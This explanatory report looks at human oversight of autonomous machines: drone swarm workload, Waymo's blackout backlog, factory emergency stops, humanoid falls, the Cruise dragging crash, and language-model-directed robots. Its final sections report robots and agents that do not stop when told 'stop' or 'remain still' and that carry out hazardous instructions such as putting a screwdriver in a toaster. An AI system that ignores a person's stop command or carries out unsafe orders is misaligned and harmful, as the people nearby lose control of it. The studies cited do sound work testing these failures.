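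These scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the score was a constant taken from a model of another task, even though one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter kept failing. The neural networks were trained on data from people supervising a simulated aircraft. Stress also raises heart and breathing rates, which probably inflated the physical part of the score while the visitors were there. The commander's own workload ratings were lower than the estimates throughout that period. The errors go in both directions, so the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3%.

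Adams and colleagues conclude emphatically that one person can direct such a swarm, because the commanders completed their missions despite frequent moments of overload. The trials are good evidence for this, but both commanders had helped to develop the system over four years, and because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. A workload score also doesn't show whether the commander would have noticed one drone flying towards a bystander. Separate safety spotters in the field watched for that.

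Other people changed batteries, ran the software that passed on commands, and walked through the launch area to reactivate disabled drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives without directly commanding the swarm. The ratio of robots to people in these trials therefore depends heavily on which people one counts.

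The day after the visitors came, the mobile network that connected the swarm failed repeatedly for an hour and a half. Each time the network restarted, the team had to restart every vehicle. No commander could have directed the swarm while the link was down. Blockages also tended to come in groups, because many vehicles took off from the same place at the same time. An average workload score can't show how a person copes with such surges. More recent research has begun to look at changing demand. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), for example, examines how changes in swarm size affect an operator's workload.

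### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights across the city went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

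Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. However, they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. It eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

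City officials questioned the company at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, which could include several by the same car. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

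The staff of Waymo's hotline for first responders were overwhelmed too. The city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The blackout had both stopped the cars and caused a surge of calls about them, so people who called the hotline to get around the first queue had to wait in a second one.

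Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars largely behaved as designed, but management and software are hard to separate here because the software determined when a car would request help. The same software and staff might have handled a smaller outage without trouble.

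More agents might not have solved the whole problem either. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention the networks, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting for an agent and how many couldn't reach one.

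### Why the average ratio hides the problem

Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, but two weeks earlier it had given Senator Markey figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars, from which a ratio can be calculated. Even an exact ratio would not have been enough to predict what happened in the blackout. The following example uses those two figures with invented request rates and answer times.

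| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that need help from time to time | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Time from one request to the next, per car | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to answer | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Agents needed | 17 | 500 |
| Cars per agent, with 70 agents | 43 | 14 |
| Fan-out | 180 | 2 |

In an ordinary hour, the 3,000 cars need 20 seconds of attention each, or 60,000 seconds in total. An agent can provide 3,600 seconds an hour, so about 17 of the 70 agents are busy at any time. In the blackout, each of the 1,000 affected cars needs an agent for one minute out of every two, which takes 500 agents. The control centre then has only a seventh of the staff it needs, even though there are a third as many affected cars per agent as there were cars per agent before.

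The 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 14 minutes. It spends one of those minutes driving, one being helped and more than 12 waiting. At any moment, about 860 cars are waiting for an agent.

This would hardly show in the weekly average. If the blackout lasts five hours and the rest of the week is normal, average demand is about 31 agents, less than half the number on duty. An auditor looking at average workload would conclude that the centre was overstaffed.

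Allowing for random variation wouldn't help much either, because cars that share software don't request help independently. A power cut can leave hundreds of them needing help within minutes, and heavy snow, a flood, an earthquake or a faulty map update could have the same effect. If requests were independent and came at the ordinary rate, 3,000 cars would need more than 35 agents at once less than 0.01% of the time. A planner who relied on this calculation could halve the staff and still expect almost no queues.

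### Preparing for requests that come together

A company planning its oversight for such events has to start from the largest number of cars that one cause could affect at once. Keeping 500 agents on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive, and in the example almost all of them would usually have nothing to do. The company can also put fewer cars on the road, reduce the time agents take to answer, or make the cars ask for help less often. If each car in the example asked every 20 minutes instead of every two, and agents took 20 seconds to answer instead of 60, 17 agents would be enough for the thousand cars in the blackout.

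Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. Soon after the blackout, it began an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. By the time of the hearing, it could also send instructions to the whole fleet. A Waymo manager said this meant that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One message then replaces thousands of answers, much as an OFFSET commander can assign a tactic instead of giving orders to each robot.

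This also removes a human check. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents used to correct them at dark intersections, which Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include. A general instruction can also be wrong in particular places. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where a car that took its turn would be breaking the rules. A mistaken message to the fleet can affect every car, rather than just one as with a mistaken answer to a single request. If the mobile network has failed, the message may not arrive, so the cars need a sensible default that works without it.

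SFCTA also reports that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most important problems first. Software could help with this sorting. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a language model that summarizes each car's situation for the operator and rates its urgency from 0 to 10. The summary is meant to reduce the part of interaction time that an operator spends understanding a new scene after switching cars. They tested the model on recorded street scenes paired with good and deliberately flawed driving plans, an easier task than ranking a thousand cars stopped at similar intersections. Sorting can help operators reach a car that is blocking an ambulance sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the other cars.

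A company could test its emergency preparations by simulating a surge in requests. It could scale up the requests from the December blackout to match the current size of its fleet, replay them to a normal shift of agents, and measure how long the slowest 5% of answers take and how many cars would be stopped in a traffic lane, where they can be a danger. It should also include calls to the hotline and repeat the test with part of the network switched off. Waymo didn't tell the hearing how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

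## Stopping a machine safely: factory robots, walking robots and the Cruise crash

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor rarely gets in anyone's way when it stops, unlike the taxis that stalled during the San Francisco blackout. Factory engineers can therefore usually treat a stop as a safe state, and they have standards for how a machine stops and how far away people must be while it does. These methods work less well for robots that fall over without power and for cars that stop in traffic.

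### The emergency stop and the three stop categories

The red emergency stop button on a factory robot works independently of the program that plans the arm's movements, so it still works if that program freezes or malfunctions. Pressing it opens electrical contacts, usually in two separate circuits in case one fails. A safety relay or a dedicated safety controller detects the open circuit and cuts power to the motors, and springs push the brakes shut. The button stays down until someone releases it, and even then the robot doesn't move until a person deliberately restarts it.

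IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | No power |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power | No power |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | Power stays on |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power. Category 0 depends least on electronics, but a heavy saw blade without a brake may coast for a long time, whereas in a category 1 stop the motor could slow it within seconds. Category 2 suits a routine pause in which an arm has to hold its position.

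Cutting a robot's power doesn't always end the harm. If its arm has pinned a worker's hand against a table, the hand stays pinned when the brakes lock, so someone must be able to release the brakes or push the arm away.

The button also works only if a person notices the danger and reaches it. An alert colleague might need a second and a half to do that, during which an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 metres. Factories therefore keep the emergency stop as a backup and rely mainly on fences and on sensors that stop the machine when someone comes too close.

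### How far away the sensor must be

A light curtain, a row of light beams that a person interrupts by walking or reaching through it, protects people only if the machine stops before they get to it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, sets out how to calculate the necessary distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

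S = (K × T) + D + Z.

S is the separation distance between the sensor and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the sensor is triggered to when the danger is over. D, which the standard writes with the subscript DS, allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before triggering it. Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

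The speed K is 2,000 mm/s for a moving arm or hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 mm, designers may use the lower speed, but the distance must then be at least 500 mm. The following examples assume 100 mm for reach and 50 mm for other uncertainties.

| Total stopping time | Distance at 2,000 mm/s | Distance at 1,600 mm/s | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
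| 0.1 s | 350 mm | Not allowed | 350 mm |
| 0.2 s | 550 mm | 470 mm | 500 mm |
| 0.5 s | 1,150 mm | 950 mm | 950 mm |
| 1.0 s | 2,150 mm | 1,750 mm | 1,750 mm |

At longer stopping times, the sensor has to be placed 160 mm further from the machine for each extra tenth of a second. Slow brakes therefore take up floor space, which gives a factory a reason to measure how quickly they stop the machine.

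On a new machine, engineers can calculate the total stopping time, T, by adding the response time of the safety system, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. They can also measure it ten times and take the highest reading. Under constant conditions, the next stop still has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower than all ten, but the difference will usually be small because the machine's stopping times vary little. Testing an empty arm at half speed and then running it fully loaded at full speed would cause a bigger error.

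The formula covers people aged 14 and over who walk or reach towards the machine. It excludes running, jumping and falling. The ISO standard also doesn't cover parts that a machine throws out or the risk of something falling, which matters for legged robots because they can fall over.

### Speed and separation monitoring

When the machine itself moves, the distance between it and a person shrinks from both sides. For cases in which the person's direction of approach is unknown, Pilz gives an extra term for the machine's own movement:

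v₀T − ½dt² + ½as².

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its deceleration, t its braking time, a the rate at which it might still accelerate before the brakes respond, and s the response time of the safety system.

Suppose a wheeled robot travels at 1 m/s, holds that speed for the 0.1 seconds its safety system takes to respond, and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 350 mm in the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop, while a person walking towards it covers 960 mm. With the same 150 mm of allowances as before, the separation distance is 1,460 mm. If the robot travels at a quarter of that speed, the distance is about 550 mm.

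A robot can use this relationship continuously, running at full speed while everyone is far away, slowing as someone approaches, and stopping if the gap gets too small. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. It lets people and robots share a space without a fence, provided the sensors detect everyone in it. A person who steps out from behind a pallet 1 metre away is too close for a robot travelling at full speed.

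ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, used to leave much of the detail on shared workspaces to a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition incorporates that specification and requires more than 20 safety functions, where the 2011 edition required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists other changes, including two classes of robot with different safety requirements, a test of the maximum force of Class I robots, and requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. For example, an intruder who raises a robot's speed limit can make a correctly calculated distance too short.

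The new edition also changes how reliable each safety function must be. *More safety for humans and machines*, published by SICK, a company that sells safety sensors, explains that the old standard often required "performance level d" regardless of the application. At that level, a safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average, which is about 170 years for a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year. Manufacturers and the companies that install robots now set the level for each function according to its risk. This avoids unnecessary spending where little can go wrong, but it also gives them a reason to judge the risk leniently, as car makers may do with the controllability classes in ISO 26262.

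### What stopping time and distance measure

Stopping time and distance are among the few direct measurements of controllability. In a factory cell, a sensor replaces the person who would have to detect the danger and decide to act, so engineers can measure everything on the left side of the time condition. They set the separation distance so that the total is shorter than the time a walking person needs to reach the hazard. An inspector can check the times with a timer and the distance with a tape measure. By contrast, takeover time usually ends at the driver's first input, before the car is under control, and a disengagement count includes no times.

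These measurements cover only part of what a supervisor does. For instance, they can't show whether anyone would notice a robot welding the wrong part, because the light curtain reacts only to people who cross it.

A machine's response time also depends on when the measurement ends. ISO ends it when the machine achieves the "intended risk reduction", and notes that this can happen while parts are still moving. An arm that has slowed to a harmless speed, for example, may be safe before it stops. A hazard can also continue when the machine's parts are still, as with ISO's example of a rotating laser beam. For most fixed machines, the difference between standing still and being safe is small enough to ignore.

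### Robots that need power to stand

A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting their power can make it fall. If a rigid, upright pole 1.7 metres tall pivots at its base and falls, its tip hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A robot whose joints go limp would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone next to it.

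None of the three stop categories fully solves this problem. In a category 0 stop, the walking robot falls. In a category 1 stop, it can kneel or sit down first, but it remains powered and moving until it has done so. In a category 2 stop, it stays standing for as long as its balance control works. Category 1 and 2 stops therefore rely on the software, sensors and motors that may have caused the emergency, whereas a factory arm's emergency stop is trustworthy largely because it doesn't need them.

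Makers can offer more than one kind of stop. Boston Dynamics' programming interface for Spot, a four-legged robot, has one emergency setting that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle on the ground first. The operator's device must also keep sending a signal, and if the signal stops, the robot sits down and cuts its own power. Spot's low body and four legs make it easier to get down safely before the power is cut than it would be for a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape. A factory can protect people from a falling humanoid with a fence that keeps them out of range, or with a scanner that makes the robot kneel before anyone gets near.

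Existing standards don't settle which of these is acceptable. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. Serbia's standards institute listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it had become a committee draft, on which national standards bodies comment. ISO still has to release a wider public draft before publication.

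ISO's *Robotics*, the entry for this draft, defines the robots the draft covers as ones that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have legs or balance on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid that helps in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction. A second part is to cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces, which will matter because a fall that is harmless in an empty aisle is dangerous at the top of a staircase. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, describes the basic question as how to design safety systems for machines that can lose stability.

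A lawsuit against Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, shows why certification could become contentious in the meantime. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. According to Futurism, he alleges that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

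The law firm DDG's summary of the complaint adds that he had urged the company to keep a certified emergency stop and objected when it ended its safety certification work. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance. The allegations don't establish how Figure's robots stop or how well, but if the company did abandon certification, customers would have lost an independent check of both.

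### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering company Exponent, and filed both with California's utilities regulator as a report on the crash (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

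The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her in the lane next to the Cruise car. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
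| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the car placed her at its side and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved to find a better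 position. With a correct map, it would apparently have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The car relied on wrong information about where the pedestrian and the lane were when it carried out the manoeuvre Cruise had designed to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's safety documents ranked the car's fallback stops by how well it could still drive, and the ranking did not account for whether someone might be under the car. A car in fairly good condition would pull over, while one that had lost its primary driving system would stop quickly in its lane.

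The car stopped the second time because her body was resisting one of its wheels and it treated the resulting difference in wheel rotation as a malfunction, not because it had recognized a person. Koopman points out that the stop was gradual, although the report calls it immediate. It took 3 seconds from a speed of at most 7.7 mph, whereas a car braking at 8 m/s² would need less than half a second. If the car had not registered a malfunction, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

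No remote operator could have intervened between the first stop and the second movement, because only a twentieth of a second separated them. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote staff before moving again after such a collision. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. Waiting might have blocked the lane for a few minutes, a minor harm compared with the injuries that moving could cause. The operator could have used the car's left camera, which showed the pedestrian's legs throughout.

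Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concludes that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the impact. Koopman cites Exponent's own calculation that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. They agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

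The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but connection problems interfered, and staff didn't mention the dragging. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far didn't establish that staff had intentionally misled the regulators. But it was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and didn't interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both parts of the report present Cruise as favourably as possible.

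Within three minutes of the crash, the car had sent Cruise's remote staff a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging, and the company initially classed the crash as minor. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### Stops that get in the way

Koopman explains that SAE defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, that risk need not be the lowest possible. The definition also doesn't cover the harm a stationary vehicle can do by being in the way.

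*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused problems. In March 2026, a robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near a mass shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way there. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked access. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

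In each case, the car reduced one risk and created another, which someone else had to deal with. The best place to stop may also change after the car has chosen one. A car waiting at the kerb is harmless until a fire engine needs the space, so the car must be able to move when a firefighter or police officer tells it to.

Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash and acknowledge that their cases are a small sample. The cases come from news reports, hearings and official documents, which rarely mention stops that went well, so they show several ways a stop can go wrong but not how often it does. The collection also mixes deliberate fallback stops with other failures, such as a car that drove away from police during a traffic stop. Those other failures are evidence about how cars respond to people in authority rather than about minimal risk conditions.

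One proposal is for cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions, with remote staff to help. In one cited experiment, software recognized almost 97% of traffic controllers' gestures, in about 0.6 seconds. The experiment used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, and smoke or bad weather could make recognition harder. Even at 97%, a car would misread about one gesture in 33, so it would need a way to check before driving through an emergency scene.

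### Testing the state after the stop

The Cruise crash shows that the measured time to reach a safe state depends heavily on when the test ends. If the test ends when the car first stops moving, the car reached its safe state 1.78 seconds after the impact. Under ISO's definition for machinery, the test continues until the danger is under control. It would still have been under way when the car came to rest for the second time, and when emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. The crews found the pedestrian trapped under the car and asked the remote staff to keep it still while they freed her.

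A test therefore has to show that the state a machine reaches is safe in its surroundings. Some of the necessary checks are simple.

| Machine | Sign that motion has ceased | What else the test must check |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | The joints stand still | Whether the arm holds its load and whether anyone is pinned |
| Walking robot | The robot stands, kneels or lies still | Whether it could still fall, and on whom |
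| Driverless car | The speed is zero | Whether anyone is underneath and whether the car blocks a track or an ambulance |

For a car, testers could place a dummy partly under the bumper, hide it from the lidar and give the car a map with the wrong lane edge. The car should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath. Testers should then change one condition at a time. With the dummy gone and the car on a railway crossing, staying put would be wrong. Running both tests would catch a car that always freezes, which would fail on the crossing, and a car that always pulls over, which would fail with the dummy underneath.

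Walking robots need to be tested in the same variety of conditions. Testers could trigger the emergency stop on level ground, on a slope and halfway through lifting a box, first with every joint working and then with one motor disabled. Person-sized dummies with force sensors would show whether the robot hits anyone when it goes down. Testers should keep recording for several minutes, because a robot that has knelt safely may still topple when its power runs out or someone tries to move it.

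## Robots directed by language models: whether a human command takes effect

An emergency stop button bypasses the software that plans a robot's movements, but saying "stop" to a robot directed by a language model works only if that software recognizes the word, interprets it and acts on it. Spoken commands can express much more than a button can, such as "not that cup, the blue one", but whether they take effect depends on how the robot's models behave.

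### Where a command enters

A current robot directed by a language model has three layers. The top layer is a language model that also processes images, interprets the request and plans the steps. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one such model, from Google DeepMind, which can talk to people, look things up online and hand each step to a lower-level model. The middle layer is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" into movements. At the bottom, fast controllers drive the motors, keep the robot balanced and enforce limits on force and speed.

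A VLA usually outputs movements in short sequences called action chunks. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a DeepMind model to the Unitree G1 humanoid, each chunk covers 1.6 seconds. The VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands and a speed and heading for the legs, and a separate controller turns these into commands for every joint. The VLA plans again only when a chunk ends, so an instruction that arrives just after a chunk starts may have no effect for 1.6 seconds.

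| Command | Where it enters | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken correction | The language model | Speech recognition, the language model, the VLA and the controllers |
| Software stop | The controllers | The link from the button, the control software and the motors |
| Hardware stop | The power supply to the motors | The stop circuit and the brakes |

A software stop makes the controllers ignore the VLA and hold the robot still or lower it to the ground. Where it acts in the software matters more than how it looks. A red button on a tablet that only sends the language model a message is equivalent to a spoken correction.

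Pushing a robot away may not count as a command. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), researchers twice held back or pushed aside a soft robot arm for about five seconds while it was feeding someone a marshmallow. Each time, the arm returned to its path and finished the task. This is useful if somebody bumps into the arm by accident, but the arm will also feed someone who pushes it away to refuse the marshmallow.

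### How long a spoken correction takes

In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot for mistakes and said "stop" when they noticed one. For one of these mistakes, they took 5.5 seconds on average with a basic robot-eye design and 4.7 seconds with a more informative one. The slowest person took 12.7 seconds. Timing began when the software function behind the faulty action started, so these times include a period before the mistake was visible.

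The robot then has to process the words. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system in which people adjust a robot's movements by speech, by touch or on a screen. At a trade fair, adjustments took an average of 15.4 seconds to take effect. After the developers rewrote the software, spoken commands took 2 to 3 seconds, and adjustments by touch or on screen took about 1 second. Most of the original delay was therefore in the software around the language model. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), about 30 seconds pass between a spoken instruction and its execution, because one model selects an action and another then checks it.

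If a person takes 4.7 seconds to object, the software takes 2.5 seconds to process the objection and the VLA then finishes a 1.6-second chunk of actions, the total delay is 8.8 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at only 0.25 m/s travels 2.2 metres. The three figures come from different robots. A stop button connected directly to the controllers would save about 4 seconds, but the person would still need just as long to notice the mistake.

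The robot can also misunderstand a command. In tests of *MOMO*'s approach, the language model interpreted commands as intended in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of adjustment. Its most common error was adding a speed change that nobody had requested.

### What the safety benchmarks test

Developers' safety reports mostly measure whether a model recognizes danger. DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about written scenarios and images, some based on real injury reports. A model's score is the share of its answers that agree with human judgements of what is safe.

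*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. In the first, the model reads about a situation, such as a three-year-old putting his grandmother's pill in his mouth, and answers questions about the likely injury and whether a given action would reduce the risk. In the second, it receives a robot's limits, such as 10 kg per arm, and must point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. In the third, it watches AI-generated videos of accidents and must identify the last moment at which someone could still have prevented the injury, which is close to estimating the time to harm.

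Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested leading models on this benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that summarizes the results, every major model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the robot's limits at least 30% of the time. Those models date from 2025, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other frontier models. But in all three parts of the benchmark, the model only answers questions or points at things, and no robot moves.

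DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with ER 2. It tests whether the planning model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, recognizes impossible tasks and asks people for clarification. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. The model does this without a human command, so the result doesn't show whether it would stop if a person told it to.

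The company doesn't offer this halting as a substitute for safety equipment. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the models' response to people entering their work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rules out safety-critical uses. One reason for caution is that when the model has to find the moment something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.5 metres in that time.

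Other researchers give hazardous instructions to embodied agents, which are AI systems with a real or simulated body, and count how often the agents refuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of these tests, most of which use household simulators. In SafeAgentBench, which has 450 hazardous tasks, the agents rejected only 5% to 10% of the dangerous instructions. Even some models that perceived their surroundings well refused almost none of the 8,100 hazardous instructions in AGENTSAFE.

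In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models directing a real two-armed robot four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. One was worded so that the robot would stab a baby doll, and four of the models refused it in most trials. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these three more than once in 20 trials. One refusal in 20 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 22%, and even at that rate the models would fail to refuse most such instructions. The models were recent, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so this weakness isn't confined to older systems.

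Refusal tests, however, measure whether a robot will overrule a person, for example by refusing to put a screwdriver in a toaster, while stopping tests measure whether a person can overrule the robot by telling it to stop. A model could do very well on one and badly on the other.

### Telling a robot to stop partway through a task

There appears to be no standard test of whether robots obey "stop", but a few research groups have run their own tests. *VITA-E* (2025) reports that a robot performing a manipulation task stopped in all 30 trials in which someone requested an emergency stop. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. The same robot sometimes failed to switch tasks when asked, because its language model misclassified the instruction as conversation and only generated a reply.

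*DeRail* (2026) reports much worse results, in simulation. The researchers further trained a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm didn't move. They then had it start ten tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and changed the instruction to "remain still" at five points in each. In all 50 runs, the gripper ended up more than 10 cm from where it had been when the instruction changed.

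| Simulated time after "remain still" | Average path length | Average distance from where it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 cm | 7 cm |
| 2.5 seconds | 20 cm | 13 cm |
| 5 seconds | 41 cm | 23 cm |

The delay from action chunks doesn't explain this, because the researchers discarded any remaining movements from the old instruction. The VLA seems to rely more on its camera images than on the words. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "remain still" from the start, the original OpenVLA-OFT still completed 60% of its tasks across four sets. It completed none when they kept the instruction but replaced the images with a plain colour. In the demonstrations a VLA learns from, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so the sight of a nearby bowl can prompt the grasp whatever the instruction.

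The stop test covers only one model. Its 100 short training examples, all with the gripper open, may be too few or too uniform to teach a robot to stop in the middle of a grasp. But other VLAs had similar trouble with ordinary corrections. In simulation, π0.5 completed the new task in 90% of runs when the instruction changed after half a second, but in only 34% when it changed after 1.25 seconds. A correction is thus least likely to work once the wrong action is well under way, which is also when a person is most likely to notice the mistake.

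*DeRail* proposes a remedy that requires no retraining. The robot calculates its next movement twice, once for the new instruction and once for a task that may be interfering, often the old one, and exaggerates the difference:

corrected movement = new + *w* × (new − old).

The weight *w* grows as the gripper gets closer to the usual path of the interfering task. Suppose the new instruction would move the robot 3 cm forward and 1 cm to the right, and the old one would move it 4 cm straight ahead. With *w* = 2, the robot moves 1 cm forward and 3 cm to the right. On a harder set of tasks, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 55%, but the rate was only 14% for the corrections given latest.

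Training can also teach a VLA to abandon a task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained never to do a particular thing, such as turn on a stove. Some left the stove off if they controlled the simulated robot from the start, but turned it on every time if they took over when the original model was halfway through. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. Liu and colleagues' own method trains the model to hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it is at any point in the forbidden task. After a takeover, models trained this way completed 1.3% of forbidden tasks, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and dropped nothing.

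This is a ban imposed through training, which differs from obeying a person's command when it is given. Liu and colleagues also chose only tasks that a scripted hold, a fixed program with no learned model, could already keep from being completed without causing an accident. A stop button that triggers that program would also prevent completion, without relying on the model. The training is more useful when nobody is there to press the button.

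### The dispute over shutdown

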